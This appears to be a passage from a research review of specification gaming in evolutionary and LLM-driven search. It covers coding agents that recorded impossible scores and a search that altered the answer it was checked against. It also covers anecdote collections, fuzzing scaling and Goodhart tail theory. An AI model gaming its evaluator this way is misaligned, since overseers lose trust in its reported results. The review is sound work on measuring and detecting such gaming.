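| gpt-5.2-codex (stronger) | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex (stronger) | No | 452 | not checked | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini (weaker) | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini (weaker) | No | 110 | not checked | 2.63586 |

Detection did not raise the stronger model's best valid scores, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the model's results. The scores were identical with and without the second agent, except when the agents could consult past attempts. In that case the score was lower with detection, at 2.63110 against 2.63599. Reviewing used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The second agent did keep false scores out of the results. Without it, the stronger model's highest recorded "sum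 of radii" exceeded ten billion. This did not spoil the search, possibly because the stronger model could match AlphaEvolve's result within about a tenth of the budget, perhaps before exploits had spread.

The study also claims that more capable models game the evaluator more. With access to past attempts, 16.6% of the stronger model's candidates were flagged, and again none of the weaker model's. But the study compared only two models on one task, with two runs per condition. The weaker model also served as the second agent in every case, so it judged its own candidates, and the study gives no error rate for its verdicts. The unreviewed runs offer some independent support, because the weaker model's highest recorded scores were all possible.

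Access to tools may matter as much as the strength of the model. The stronger model wrote about 1,500 candidates per run through OpenEvolve without recording an impossible score. OpenEvolve requests one edit at a time and gives the model no access to files. As a coding agent in Vesper, the same model recorded impossible sums above ten billion from fewer than half as many candidates. Poudel and colleagues expect, but did not test, that a model that reasons before answering would respect an unenforced lock better than the one they used. The Vesper results give some reason to doubt this.

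### Does more search get past what the model already proposes?

If the model's weights never change, a search may eventually stop producing new ideas. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared search with a fixed model against reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. They built 72 simulated settings governed by written rules. In 32 of them, the rules came from real regulations with the later amendments removed, so they knew which loopholes people had once found. One model wrote plans to score as highly as possible under the rules, with no instruction to look for loopholes, and a second model worked out what each plan would achieve.

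All the methods could generate the same number of plans. Best-of-N generated them in a single round without feedback. IterPrompt generated plans in rounds and added a new rule to the prompt whenever a plan exploited a loophole. EvoPrompt kept a population of plans and had the language model recombine and mutate them. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found. The researchers planted the loopholes in the synthetic settings, and the fictional settings moved the same loopholes to invented worlds.

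| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| IterPrompt | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations, and evolution did no better than taking many samples at once (best-of-N). Liu and colleagues explain that best-of-N and IterPrompt stayed close to what the initial model already wrote. EvoPrompt, the evolutionary method, moved further away, but largely towards implausible plans. When a model rated feasibility from 1 to 4, EvoPrompt's plans averaged 1.9, compared with 2.8 for those from reinforcement learning. In a setting about social-media engagement, the best plan from reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as high under the rules as the best from IterPrompt.

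These results suggest, but don't prove, that there is a limit to what search with a fixed model can find. Liu and colleagues compared the methods at only one budget, and the fixed-model methods might have caught up with more plans. Reinforcement learning also lost its lead in the settings where the loopholes were planted. Liu and colleagues think those settings mainly test whether a method can spot a loophole, while real regulations also reward continuing to adapt after earlier loopholes have closed.

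The circle-packing experiments did vary the budget. OpenEvolve with the model gpt-5.2 reached 2.419 with 40 million tokens and levelled off at 2.502 with 146 million. Fixed weights were only part of the obstacle, because the ceiling also depended on how the search used the model. The weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini, also with fixed weights, reached 2.636 as a coding agent in Vesper with about 110 candidates, but only 2.481 through OpenEvolve with nearly 1,500.

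Poudel and colleagues ran into a similar limit with their cache policies. Their best policy relied on three measurements, all documented in the starting program. The four runs that included the two missing slices lasted 2,000 iterations in total, but none of the programs they produced used any of these measurements. After the researchers rewrote the starting program so that the code around the formula required the measurements, a single run of 500 iterations used one of them and scored 90.1.

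## What can a collection of anecdotes show about frequency?

Many of the exploits described so far, from Sims's falling creatures to the blinking platforms in Q\*bert, are widely known because they appear in collections. A reader who sees dozens of these cases together may conclude that evolutionary algorithms often game their scores, or that they do so more often as computers get faster. Whether the collections support either conclusion depends on how their editors gathered the cases.

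### How the collections were made

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 stories for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, which gave researchers a reason to send in their best stories. The collection groups surprises into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging, results that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. Only the first two concern exploits, and they contain 11 of the paper's 27 titled entries, some of which tell several stories.

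Dharna and colleagues published a sequel in August 2026, with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved, and the other 10 came from published papers, interviews and blog posts. The editors asked on social media and through their own networks for stories of AI surprising its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached some researchers directly, including people who had already told them a suitable story. Only a handful of the 26 anecdotes involve evolutionary search.

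The third collection is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna started in 2018 with 30 cases, mostly from other people's lists. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition of specification gaming. By April 2020 the list had grown to around 60 cases, according to Krakovna and colleagues.

The three collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some exploits twice. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list stored in 2024, cites Lehman and colleagues for at least 12 entries, and Layzell's radio is in both Krakovna's list and the 2026 collection. Some entries also cover more exploits than others. Sims's falling, twitching and colliding creatures each have a row in the spreadsheet, while a single row covers four exploits from a game of hide-and-seek.

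Even the facts of a case can differ between collections. Lehman and colleagues attribute the baiting trick in Q\*bert to a bug that stopped the game from counting a lost life. In Krakovna's list, the player does lose a life but earns enough points for a new one. The trick is a simulator bug in the first account but a loophole in the second, so a tally of bugs and loopholes would depend on which collection was used.

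### The missing denominator

To get an exploit rate from a collection, one would have to know how many experiments it was drawn from. None of the three editors could have known this, because nobody keeps a register of evolutionary experiments. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = experiments × exploit rate × share of exploits reported

The exploit rate here is per experiment, not per run. Suppose researchers had run 100,000 experiments, and all 90 submissions to Lehman and colleagues had described an exploit, each from a different experiment. The table shows the exploit rate for three reporting habits.

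| Share of exploits reported | Total number of exploits | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 90% |

The same 90 reports are consistent with a rate of 0.9% or 90%, and neither is absurd. A 90% rate would not mean that 90% of experiments failed, because an experiment can contain an exploit and still end well, as several of Sims's did. A different guess about the number of experiments would change every rate in the table.

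The share of exploits reported depends on how often researchers notice an exploit and how often they then tell the collectors. If they notice one in ten and report one in a hundred of those, the collectors hear of one in a thousand.

A researcher can easily miss an exploit whose score is believable. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which Martin Klissarov and others trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, found somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent was credited with success in 40% of its games. When the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen kept changing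 its appearance at random. Sooner or later a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted this as reaching the goal.

If the researchers had recorded only the 40% success rate, which looks like good progress on a hard task, the exploit might have been published as an advance. Lehman and colleagues advise people in their field to watch their simulated solutions regularly, but a collection of anecdotes doesn't show how many experimenters do so.

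### Which exploits reach a collection

Some exploits are much more likely than others to be retold. Before 2018, most of these stories spread through talks and conversations, where a robot that somersaults instead of jumping makes a good story. Editors then choose the best of what they receive. The 2026 call favoured alarming cases as well as surprising ones, and the people approached directly probably had something to tell. Researchers whose experiments had all worked as intended had nothing to submit, however many they had run.

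Exploits also go unpublished for other reasons. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat them as obstacles, so they fix the bug and continue the experiment they had planned. By convention, a paper then presents the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Surprise also seems too subjective for a scientific paper, and the exploit often has nothing to do with the paper's question. Lehman and colleagues add that researchers have probably forgotten many other cases, and that some stories are lost when people retire.

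These biases push a count in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either, so we can't assume they cancel out. The cases in the collections are probably more extreme than the average exploit, though, because people are more likely to notice an exploit that beats legitimate solutions by a factor of ten than one that adds 3% to the score and looks like ordinary progress. Gallego found his 11 programs with narrowly tuned code only by testing them in a setting withheld from selection, and few of them would have made entertaining anecdotes.

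Eleven of the 27 entries (41%) concern exploits, but that fraction is no more useful as an estimate, because the editors chose stories for their interest and may also have wanted a good spread of topics. Editors assembling a book on biology could have drawn a very different fraction from the same 90 submissions.

### Why a count by year would mislead

Without the missing denominator, a rising number of reports doesn't show that exploits are becoming more common. A rise in reports per experiment would show this if the share of exploits reported stayed constant. But the number of experiments has presumably grown as computing has become cheaper, and so has interest in collecting exploits. Suppose that in one period researchers run 10,000 experiments, 10% of them contain an exploit, and one exploit in 100 reaches a collection, giving 10 reports. In a later period they run 100,000 experiments,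 5% contain an exploit, and one exploit in 50 reaches a collection. There are now 100 reports, ten times as many, even though the rate of exploits has halved.

Krakovna's list shows how strongly interest can affect such a count. According to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a discussion page about the list, recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions. Of the first 50 entries in the copy stored in 2024, which is in alphabetical order, 26 date from 2017 to 2019, around the time the list began, and only one is later. The cases from language models show that gaming continued after 2019, so the more likely explanation for the drop is that people added to the list more slowly.

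The dates can also be wrong by years. The list gives 2018 for Punch's superimposed carbon atoms because Lehman and colleagues published the story then. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the search had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. His account appeared in August 2026, more than two years after FunSearch's results.

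Greater vigilance also complicates the trend, because researchers who have read the collections may notice more exploits but also prevent some by writing better fitness functions. Lehman and colleagues think that experience improves people's intuitions, although even seasoned researchers get comical results when they first explore a new simulation.

### What a single case can establish

The cases can still be evidence for the many claims about gaming that don't concern frequency. One well-documented example is enough to show that an evolutionary algorithm can exploit a collision bug, even if the editor picked it for its humour.

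The collections also show that exploits take many forms. Krakovna's list includes a four-legged robot evolved to carry a ball on its back. The robot dropped the ball into one of its leg joints and wiggled across the floor, so the ball never fell. In another entry, a creature scored by its average height was meant to cling to a ceiling, but it used a fault in the physics engine to leave the simulated room. A safeguard against one of these exploits would not prevent the other.

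Some entries fit the definition of specification gaming only loosely. In a 1994 simulation by Larry Yaeger, creatures needed energy to survive, but giving birth used none. One species hardly moved and spent most of its time mating, then ate its young. The list includes this as an example, but if survival was the only requirement, the cannibals met it, as the parasites in Tierra did. A stricter curator would leave them out, which would lower the total without any change in how often evolution produces such behavior.

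Anecdotes can be strong evidence about causes when the experimenter changed one thing and watched what happened. Ellefsen and colleagues ran a small controlled experiment of this kind when they randomised the order of food and poison. Punch's story is weaker evidence about causes because the collaboration ended before anyone had a model that the search could not exploit.

Several cases also show that exploits can return after a repair, as Krcah and Ofria found. Others show that similar exploits occur under different search methods. Dharna and colleagues compare the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows with a humanoid, trained by Sumeet Batra and others in 2024, that moved forward on its hips with almost no foot contact. They conclude from such parallels that gaming is not limited to one algorithm. The conclusion is sound, but it leaves open whether gaming is equally common across algorithms.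 The elbow walk also met the goal set for the search, so the two cases are more alike in behaviour than in gaming.

### What practitioners say

Researchers who have run these searches for years know of many experiments that never reached a collection, so their general impressions deserve some weight. Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) goes further, claiming that nearly all practitioners have seen undesirable behaviour maximise an intuitive fitness function.

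The first statement ranks gaming against other kinds of surprise but does not give its rate among experiments. If one experiment in 100 produced a surprise and most surprises were gaming, gaming would be the most common kind of surprise and still be rare. Lehman and colleagues also infer from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, but the inference also requires knowing how many experiments were run in total.

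The second statement sets a rough lower limit on the rate. Suppose that a typical practitioner runs 100 separate experiments in a career and that each has a 3% chance of containing an exploit that the practitioner notices. The chance of meeting at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

So "nearly all of us" fits a rate of 3% per experiment. It fits 30% or 90% equally well, because at those rates a practitioner would be almost certain to see an exploit eventually. It doesn't fit a rate of one in 10,000, at which only about 1% of practitioners would ever see one. If the testimony is right, gaming is not a rare event confined to a few careless people.

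Impressions from newer searches are similar. Bäuerle and colleagues call gaming "a frequent failure pattern" in AlphaEvolve experiments. Novikov feels that searches that judge a language model's code by running it are particularly prone to gaming, probably more so than searches that evolve more restricted kinds of object. He has seen many such searches, and the idea is plausible because code can interfere with its own evaluation. But he is comparing cases from memory, and a program that changes the answers it is checked against is easier to remember than a mediocre program that doesn't cheat.

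Lehman and colleagues suggested replacing such impressions with a survey of how often researchers in the field experience surprise. They noted that the survey would rely on self-reports, which would probably be expensive to check, for instance against physiological signals recorded while people worked. No one seems to have published such a survey. The work of Bäuerle and colleagues is perhaps the closest, but it followed a small group who all used one system. A count of how many of the group's experiments contained an exploit would be much better evidence of frequency than a description of exploits as "frequent".

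A survey about surprise would also be an imperfect measure of exploits, since researchers may be surprised by a good solution and no longer surprised by an exploit. Asking about exploits directly would be better, and asking about each person's most recent project instead of their whole career would reduce the bias toward memorable cases. The survey should go to a random sample, for example of authors at a conference, because volunteers are likely to be those with stories. Even with a random sample, the results could mislead if many people don't reply. Suppose that 1,000 researchers receive the questionnaire, 200 answer, and 60 of those report an exploit. The rate among replies is 30%, but among all 1,000 it could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others had met an exploit, to 86%, if all of them had. The survey would also miss any exploits that nobody noticed.

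### Sorting the cases by search budget

The collections might still be useful if someone recorded how large a search each exploit had needed. Krakovna's list has columns for the title, description, authors, source and credit, but none for search size. Lehman and colleagues say that exploits appeared "almost immediately" or "after several generations", without giving population sizes or numbers of evaluations.

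The original papers can fill some of these gaps, but they often describe searches run after the flaw was fixed. All of Feldt's published runs, for example, took place after he had fixed his simulator. Coding a case properly requires the population size, the generation in which the exploit first appeared, and the number of runs with and without it. Much of that information may survive only in old notebooks, or not at all.

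Even complete budget figures would not give a rate, because the collection would still omit searches without exploits. Suppose a collection contains 15 exploits from small searches and five from large ones. If researchers had run 10,000 small searches and 100 large ones, the rate of reported exploits would be higher for large searches (5%) than for small ones (0.15%), even though small searches produced more of them.

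A comparison group could partly solve this problem. Epidemiologists study rare diseases by comparing patients with similar healthy people, and researchers could likewise compare exploit cases with similar searches that an audit had found clean. Suppose 20 of 40 exploit cases came from large searches, but only 10 of 40 clean searches were large. The odds of a search being large would be 1 to 1 among the exploit cases and 1 to 3 among the clean searches, so large searches would have three times the odds of containing an exploit. This works only if exploits from large and small searches are equally likely to be reported. If exploits from large searches were three times as likely to reach a collection, that would be enough to produce the difference. Such a bias is quite possible, since the BBC reported the Q\*bert exploits, which came from a large search.

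The cases can still refute a claim that allows no exceptions, because one counterexample is enough, no matter how many experiments went unreported. Two of them refute the claim that gaming requires a powerful search. Feldt's brake controllers exploited the simulator almost immediately, and Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers did well in the early, mostly random generations.

An environment can have flaws that earlier searches missed. The NetHack agent found the hallucination trick, which none of the algorithms previously tested there had discovered. Klissarov and his colleagues suspect that their method explored the game more deeply and so came across rarer parts of its rules. The effect of a larger budget on the exploit rate depends on how many exploits a weak search can reach and how many need a better one, which we can't learn from the collections.

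## How should the number and size of exploits grow with the search budget, in theory?

Collections of cases don't show how gaming depends on search budget, but probability theory can show which relationships are possible and what each would require. The simplest model is independent sampling, in which the computer draws every candidate at random, without selection.

### Finding exploits by chance

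If each evaluation has the same probability *p* of hitting a particular exploit, the chance of at least one hit in *N* evaluations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If an exploit occurs in one candidate in a million, the chance of finding it at least once is 9.5% with 100,000 evaluations, 63% with a million and 99.995% with ten million. When the chance is small, doubling the budget almost doubles it. Once the budget is several times 1/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of candidates with the exploit, a larger budget barely raises the chance.

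If the experimenter divides a million evaluations into ten runs of 100,000, the chance of finding at least one exploit is still 63%, but the exploit rate per run is only 9.5%. The rate per run therefore rises with the length of the run.

Most tasks probably have several exploits, some much rarer than others. The table gives the chance of finding each of three exploits, which occur in one in 10³, one in 10⁵ and one in 10⁷ candidates.

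| Evaluations | 1 in 10³ | 1 in 10⁵ | 1 in 10⁷ | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 99.995% | 9.5% | 2.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.995% | 3.0 |

Each new exploit takes about a hundred times more search to find than the one before. But the share of runs with an exploit hardly changes after 10,000 evaluations, because by then nearly every run contains the most common one. Beyond that point, more search appears to produce more gaming only if we count kinds of exploit rather than affected runs.

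### The cost of rare bugs in fuzzing

Software testers have measured how much search a rare find takes much more thoroughly than evolutionary researchers have. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs to make it crash. Many fuzzers use a form of evolutionary search. They keep any input that reaches a new part of the tested program's code, then mutate it to produce more inputs.

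In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran one fuzzer, LibFuzzer, for six hours on each of 263 open-source programs, with four repetitions. They also ran it 20 times on each of 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability. They ran a second fuzzer, AFL, for at least four days on six more programs, with ten repetitions. They then simulated having more machines by dividing the recorded discovery times by the number of machines, so a bug found after an hour on one machine counted as found after half an hour on two. This assumes that machines can share discoveries without any overhead.

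On the 25 test-suite programs, the number of additional vulnerabilities found in eight minutes rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of machines doubled, from one up to 32. A linear fit against the number of doublings explained 97% of the variation. Böhme and Falk conclude that each new bug might require twice as many machines. Finding the same bugs again takes much less computation than finding new ones. One machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose its share of the vulnerabilities, and 512 machines would take less than a minute.

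Their explanation is the discovery formula, added up over all the bugs:

expected number found = the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ over every bug *i*

The expected number of bugs found grows by a constant amount with each doubling of the search budget if the probabilities of finding each bug are spread over many orders of magnitude. In one simulation, 1,000 bugs had rarities spread evenly over 32 doublings, so each doubling of the search found about 31 more. Growth is not constant if there is only one bug, or if all bugs are equally rare, because then nearly all of them appear at about the same budget.

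Some programs did not fit the rule. With AFL, coverage of three of the six programs grew less and less with each doubling, and in 45 minutes 64 machines covered no more of the code in Wireshark, a network tool, than eight did. Coverage growth for another program, libxml2, unexpectedly sped up. When Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months, they found two separate phases of straight-line growth. A search that seems to be levelling off may therefore still reach a new region.

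Later evidence mostly supports the rule. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and others in which code coverage also grew roughly with the logarithm of time. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) describes the same diminishing returns and notes that testing many programs briefly finds bugs more efficiently than testing a few for a long time. The main challenge came from *UltraFuzz* (2020), which reports that an optimised parallel fuzzer's speed grew more than proportionally with the number of machines, and suggests that this might undermine the rule.

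The two results are compatible, because Böhme and Falk assume the same fuzzer throughout, while a better one can find rare bugs more often. Sharing discoveries between machines also matters. In a small test by Böhme and Falk, 32 fuzzers that shared their discoveries covered far more code than 32 that didn't, and the separate ones did little better than fuzzers that used no feedback. Separate evolutionary runs have the same limitation, since none can build on what another has found.

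Fuzzing is only an analogy, however, because any input that causes a crash counts as a find, while an exploit must also score well. Nobody seems to have measured whether the exploits of a typical fitness function vary as widely in probability. If they do, the number of kinds found should grow slowly with the budget, while the exploit rate should depend mainly on the most common kinds.

### How selection magnifies errors

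Severity is the amount by which a candidate's score exceeds its true quality. It needs a different model from the chance of finding an exploit, because a search can find an exploit without finding a large one. In one such model, each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the search picks the highest-scoring of *N* candidates. The winner's error, which is its severity, is probably positive because an overestimate helps a candidate win.

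If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the largest of 10,000 about 3.9, and the largest of a million about 4.9. The winner's error is smaller than this maximum because winning also depends on quality. The next table assumes that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively.

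| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 2.2 |

Exploit severity, the gap between the winner's score and its true quality, about doubles when the number of candidates grows 10,000-fold. The winner's true quality also doubles, so error makes up a fifth of its score at every budget.

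How exploits grow with the search budget depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of distributions in which the largest of *N* values grows roughly as (log *N*)^(1/θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Log *N* triples when the number of candidates rises from 100 to a million, so the largest error grows by a factor of about 1.7 when θ is 2, 3 when θ is 1, and 9 when θ is one half. With a still heavier tail, where the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*³, the largest error grows about 22-fold over the same range.

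*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure), explains why the tail matters so much. Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus some error. In a normal distribution, extreme values quickly become rarer, and fewer than 1% of values that are at least 4 standard deviations above average exceed 5. If quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from 3 of each as from one of them alone. If both have a heavier tail, where the likelihood of a value *x* falls as *e* to the power −√*x*, a score of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come from one value of 100 as from two values of 50. The highest-scoring candidate then tends to be either excellent or badly overrated, and if error has a heavier tail than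 quality, it is almost always overrated.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider the case where quality and error are independent. They prove that if large errors become rare faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the winner's expected quality rises without limit as selection becomes stricter. They also prove that if error has a tail heavier than an exponential, and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the winner's expected quality eventually falls back to that of a candidate picked at random. By the same argument with quality and error swapped, if quality has the much heavier tail, the winner's expected error returns to average.

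They also tested finite budgets, picking the highest-scoring of 1 to 65,536 simulated candidates and repeating each choice 100 times. With normal errors, the winner's quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, quality usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 candidates and then declined, though in one of six combinations the peak came much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, picking the highest score hardly improved quality.

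Whether real errors have light or heavy tails may depend on the evaluator. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails when they examined two models that score text, including the models' scores for 30,000 random sequences. But such models are very different from a physics simulator. Feldt's invalid forces and Punch's superimposed atoms produced scores that an accumulation of small errors would not explain, which suggests that broken evaluators can have heavy-tailed errors or something worse.

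### When errors depend on the solution

Independence between true performance and measurement error is a poor assumption for many exploits. The tower shape that earned Krcah's creature a high score also made it unable to jump. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* describes a related failure, in which selection pushes candidates out of the region where a measure was accurate. One review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of smiling faces, which normally indicate happy people but would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans.

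Even light-tailed errors can stop selection from improving quality if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only candidates with quality between −1 and 1 have any error. That error is normal with a variance of 4, and it averages zero at every level of quality. Under strict selection the mediocre candidates win, because the excellent ones have no error to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues say that the winner's quality approaches 0, but direct calculation shows that it approaches 1. In either case it stops improving, whereas with independent errors of the same size it would keep rising without limit.

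Selection can also do harm in such cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which extra optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that, for some combinations of quality and heavy-tailed error, a slightly lighter tail makes quality fall faster, so the tails alone are not enough to predict the effect of more search.

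A simpler model treats exploits as a separate kind of candidate. Rank all possible candidates by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let quality equal this rank except for the top 0.1%, which are worthless exploits. The best-scoring of *n* random candidates then has an expected quality of

*n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.999ⁿ⁺¹

| Candidates | Chance of including an exploit | Winner's expected quality |
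|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

Quality rises while extra candidates mostly add better legitimate solutions, then falls as an exploit becomes likely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold in its analysis of best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a scoring model picks one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall as common in such systems.

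The turning point can be extremely sensitive to the scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) assumes that correct and incorrect answers have separate normal score distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the highest incorrect score catches up at roughly

*n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

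Here μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation, with *c* for correct answers and *w* for wrong ones. Suppose correct answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 9. The wrong answers catch up at about 260 candidates if their standard deviation is 1.3, but at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. The formula is an approximation and ignores how rare each kind of answer is. Still, an experimenter with a few hundred test scores could hardly estimate the two standard deviations well enough to know whether a planned search would pass the threshold.

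One proposed remedy is to draw candidates at random, giving high scorers a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot-control models with 75 candidates per choice. The method helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error.

### Why evolution differs from independent sampling

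Evolution changes the probability *p* during the search. Suppose an exploit needs three particular mutations, each of which occurs in one offspring in 1,000. Only one offspring in a billion would have all three at once. But if each mutation raises the score by itself, selection can spread the first before the second appears. The search then needs about 1,000 evaluations on average to produce each mutation, plus the generations it takes to spread. Sims's falling creatures could evolve in steps like this, because every increase in height raised the score.

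Similarly, feedback about newly reached code lets a fuzzer get gradually deeper into a program (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing*). But selection can't guide the search to an exploit if partial progress towards it earns nothing, and if partial progress lowers the score, selection removes the candidates that have come closest.

Ordinary progress can also make an exploit reachable. In Q\*bert, a player had to finish a level before it could trigger the blinking bug. Suppose a population needs 500,000 evaluations to acquire such a skill, and afterwards one evaluation in 100,000 triggers the bug. The chance that the search has found the bug is zero at 500,000 evaluations, 63% at 600,000 and 99% at a million. A pilot run of fewer than 500,000 evaluations would therefore miss it.

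Once evolution finds an exploit, selection multiplies it. Under independent sampling, an exploit that has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in each sample makes up about 0.1% of candidates however long the search lasts. Under evolution, it can fill most of the population within a few generations, and mutation then produces thousands of variants. Some may have larger false scores, so severity can keep growing after the exploit rate has stopped rising.

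Kwa and colleagues saw a similar progression in reinforcement learning when they added a heavy-tailed error to a language model's reward. The added reward depended on how often the model used the word "the". Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it repeated the word constantly, and its reward passed a billion.

A bounded task leaves less room for such growth. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* compared evolution with independent sampling on the transaction benchmark. AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of sampling, with equal numbers of either programs or tokens. It had found its exploit early and with few tokens, so further search added nothing. After an audit removed the exploits from both methods' results, the ratio fell to 1.02. Sampling had apparently found no exploit as large. This fits the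 idea that evolution can reach exploits that sampling misses, but it is evidence from only one task.

Convergence has the opposite effect. If a population settles on designs from which no likely mutation leads to the exploit, *p* falls almost to zero and further generations don't help. Suppose 40% of runs enter a region from which the exploit is reachable and the others get stuck elsewhere. The exploit rate then rises towards 40% but no higher, even if each run continues for a billion evaluations. The share of runs that enter that region depends partly on how the experimenter divides a fixed budget between population size and generations, so the number of evaluations alone does not determine the exploit rate.

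*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled the discovery of software vulnerabilities and found a similar contrast between methods. In its model, simple fuzzers that mutate inputs without feedback stopped finding vulnerabilities after a few months, while the three other approaches were still finding them after ten years.

### When gaming should rise, level off or fall

The exploit rate should rise with the budget if exploits exist but are still rare at the smaller budget, and if the search can still reach them. Severity should also rise if false scores have no upper limit, or a limit far above what the search has reached. Both can rise while solutions improve, as happens when errors are independent and normally distributed, so a growing gap between score and quality does not prove that the extra search was wasted.

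Gaming should level off if even a small search finds the most common exploit and that exploit already has the highest possible score, as GenProg's empty list did. An experimenter can deliberately cap the score, but a cap hides real differences between high scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping a stock-trading program's rewards would leave it no incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses. Gaming can also level off because populations have converged, and then a few new runs may reveal more than many extra generations.

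A larger search budget can make a run less likely to end with an exploit if a legitimate solution outscores every exploit. Suppose candidates are sampled independently, an exploit worth 10 points occurs in one candidate in 1,000, and a legitimate solution worth 12 occurs in one in 100,000. Everything else scores less than 10. A run then ends with the exploit if it finds the exploit but not the legitimate solution.

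| Evaluations | Runs that end with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

On this task, comparing 100 evaluations with 10,000 could lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing 10,000 with a million. The longest runs still almost always encounter the exploit, so the fall in exploits appears only among the final winners. Evolution would also need a route from the exploit to the better solution, which Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers often lacked. If instead the legitimate solution is common and a higher-scoring exploit is rare, small searches end with the legitimate solution and large ones with the exploit.

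Repairing exploits also lowers the share of runs that contain one as total search accumulates, provided that the set of exploits is finite and the repairs add no new ones. With the three exploits that occur in one candidate in 10³, 10⁵ and 10⁷, 99.995% of runs of 10,000 evaluations contain an exploit at first. Patching the most common exploit reduces this to about 9.6%, and patching the next reduces it to 0.1%. Longer runs still find more exploits than shorter ones. After both repairs, a run of a million evaluations has a 9.5% chance of finding the last exploit.

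Shape of Code (2023), a software engineering blog, describes a test in which eight fuzzers found 77 distinct bugs in JasPer, an image-processing program. Nobody fixed the bugs during the test, so the fuzzers kept finding the same ones. Google does fix the bugs its fuzzers report, and Böhme and Falk observe that the same machines then find fewer new ones.

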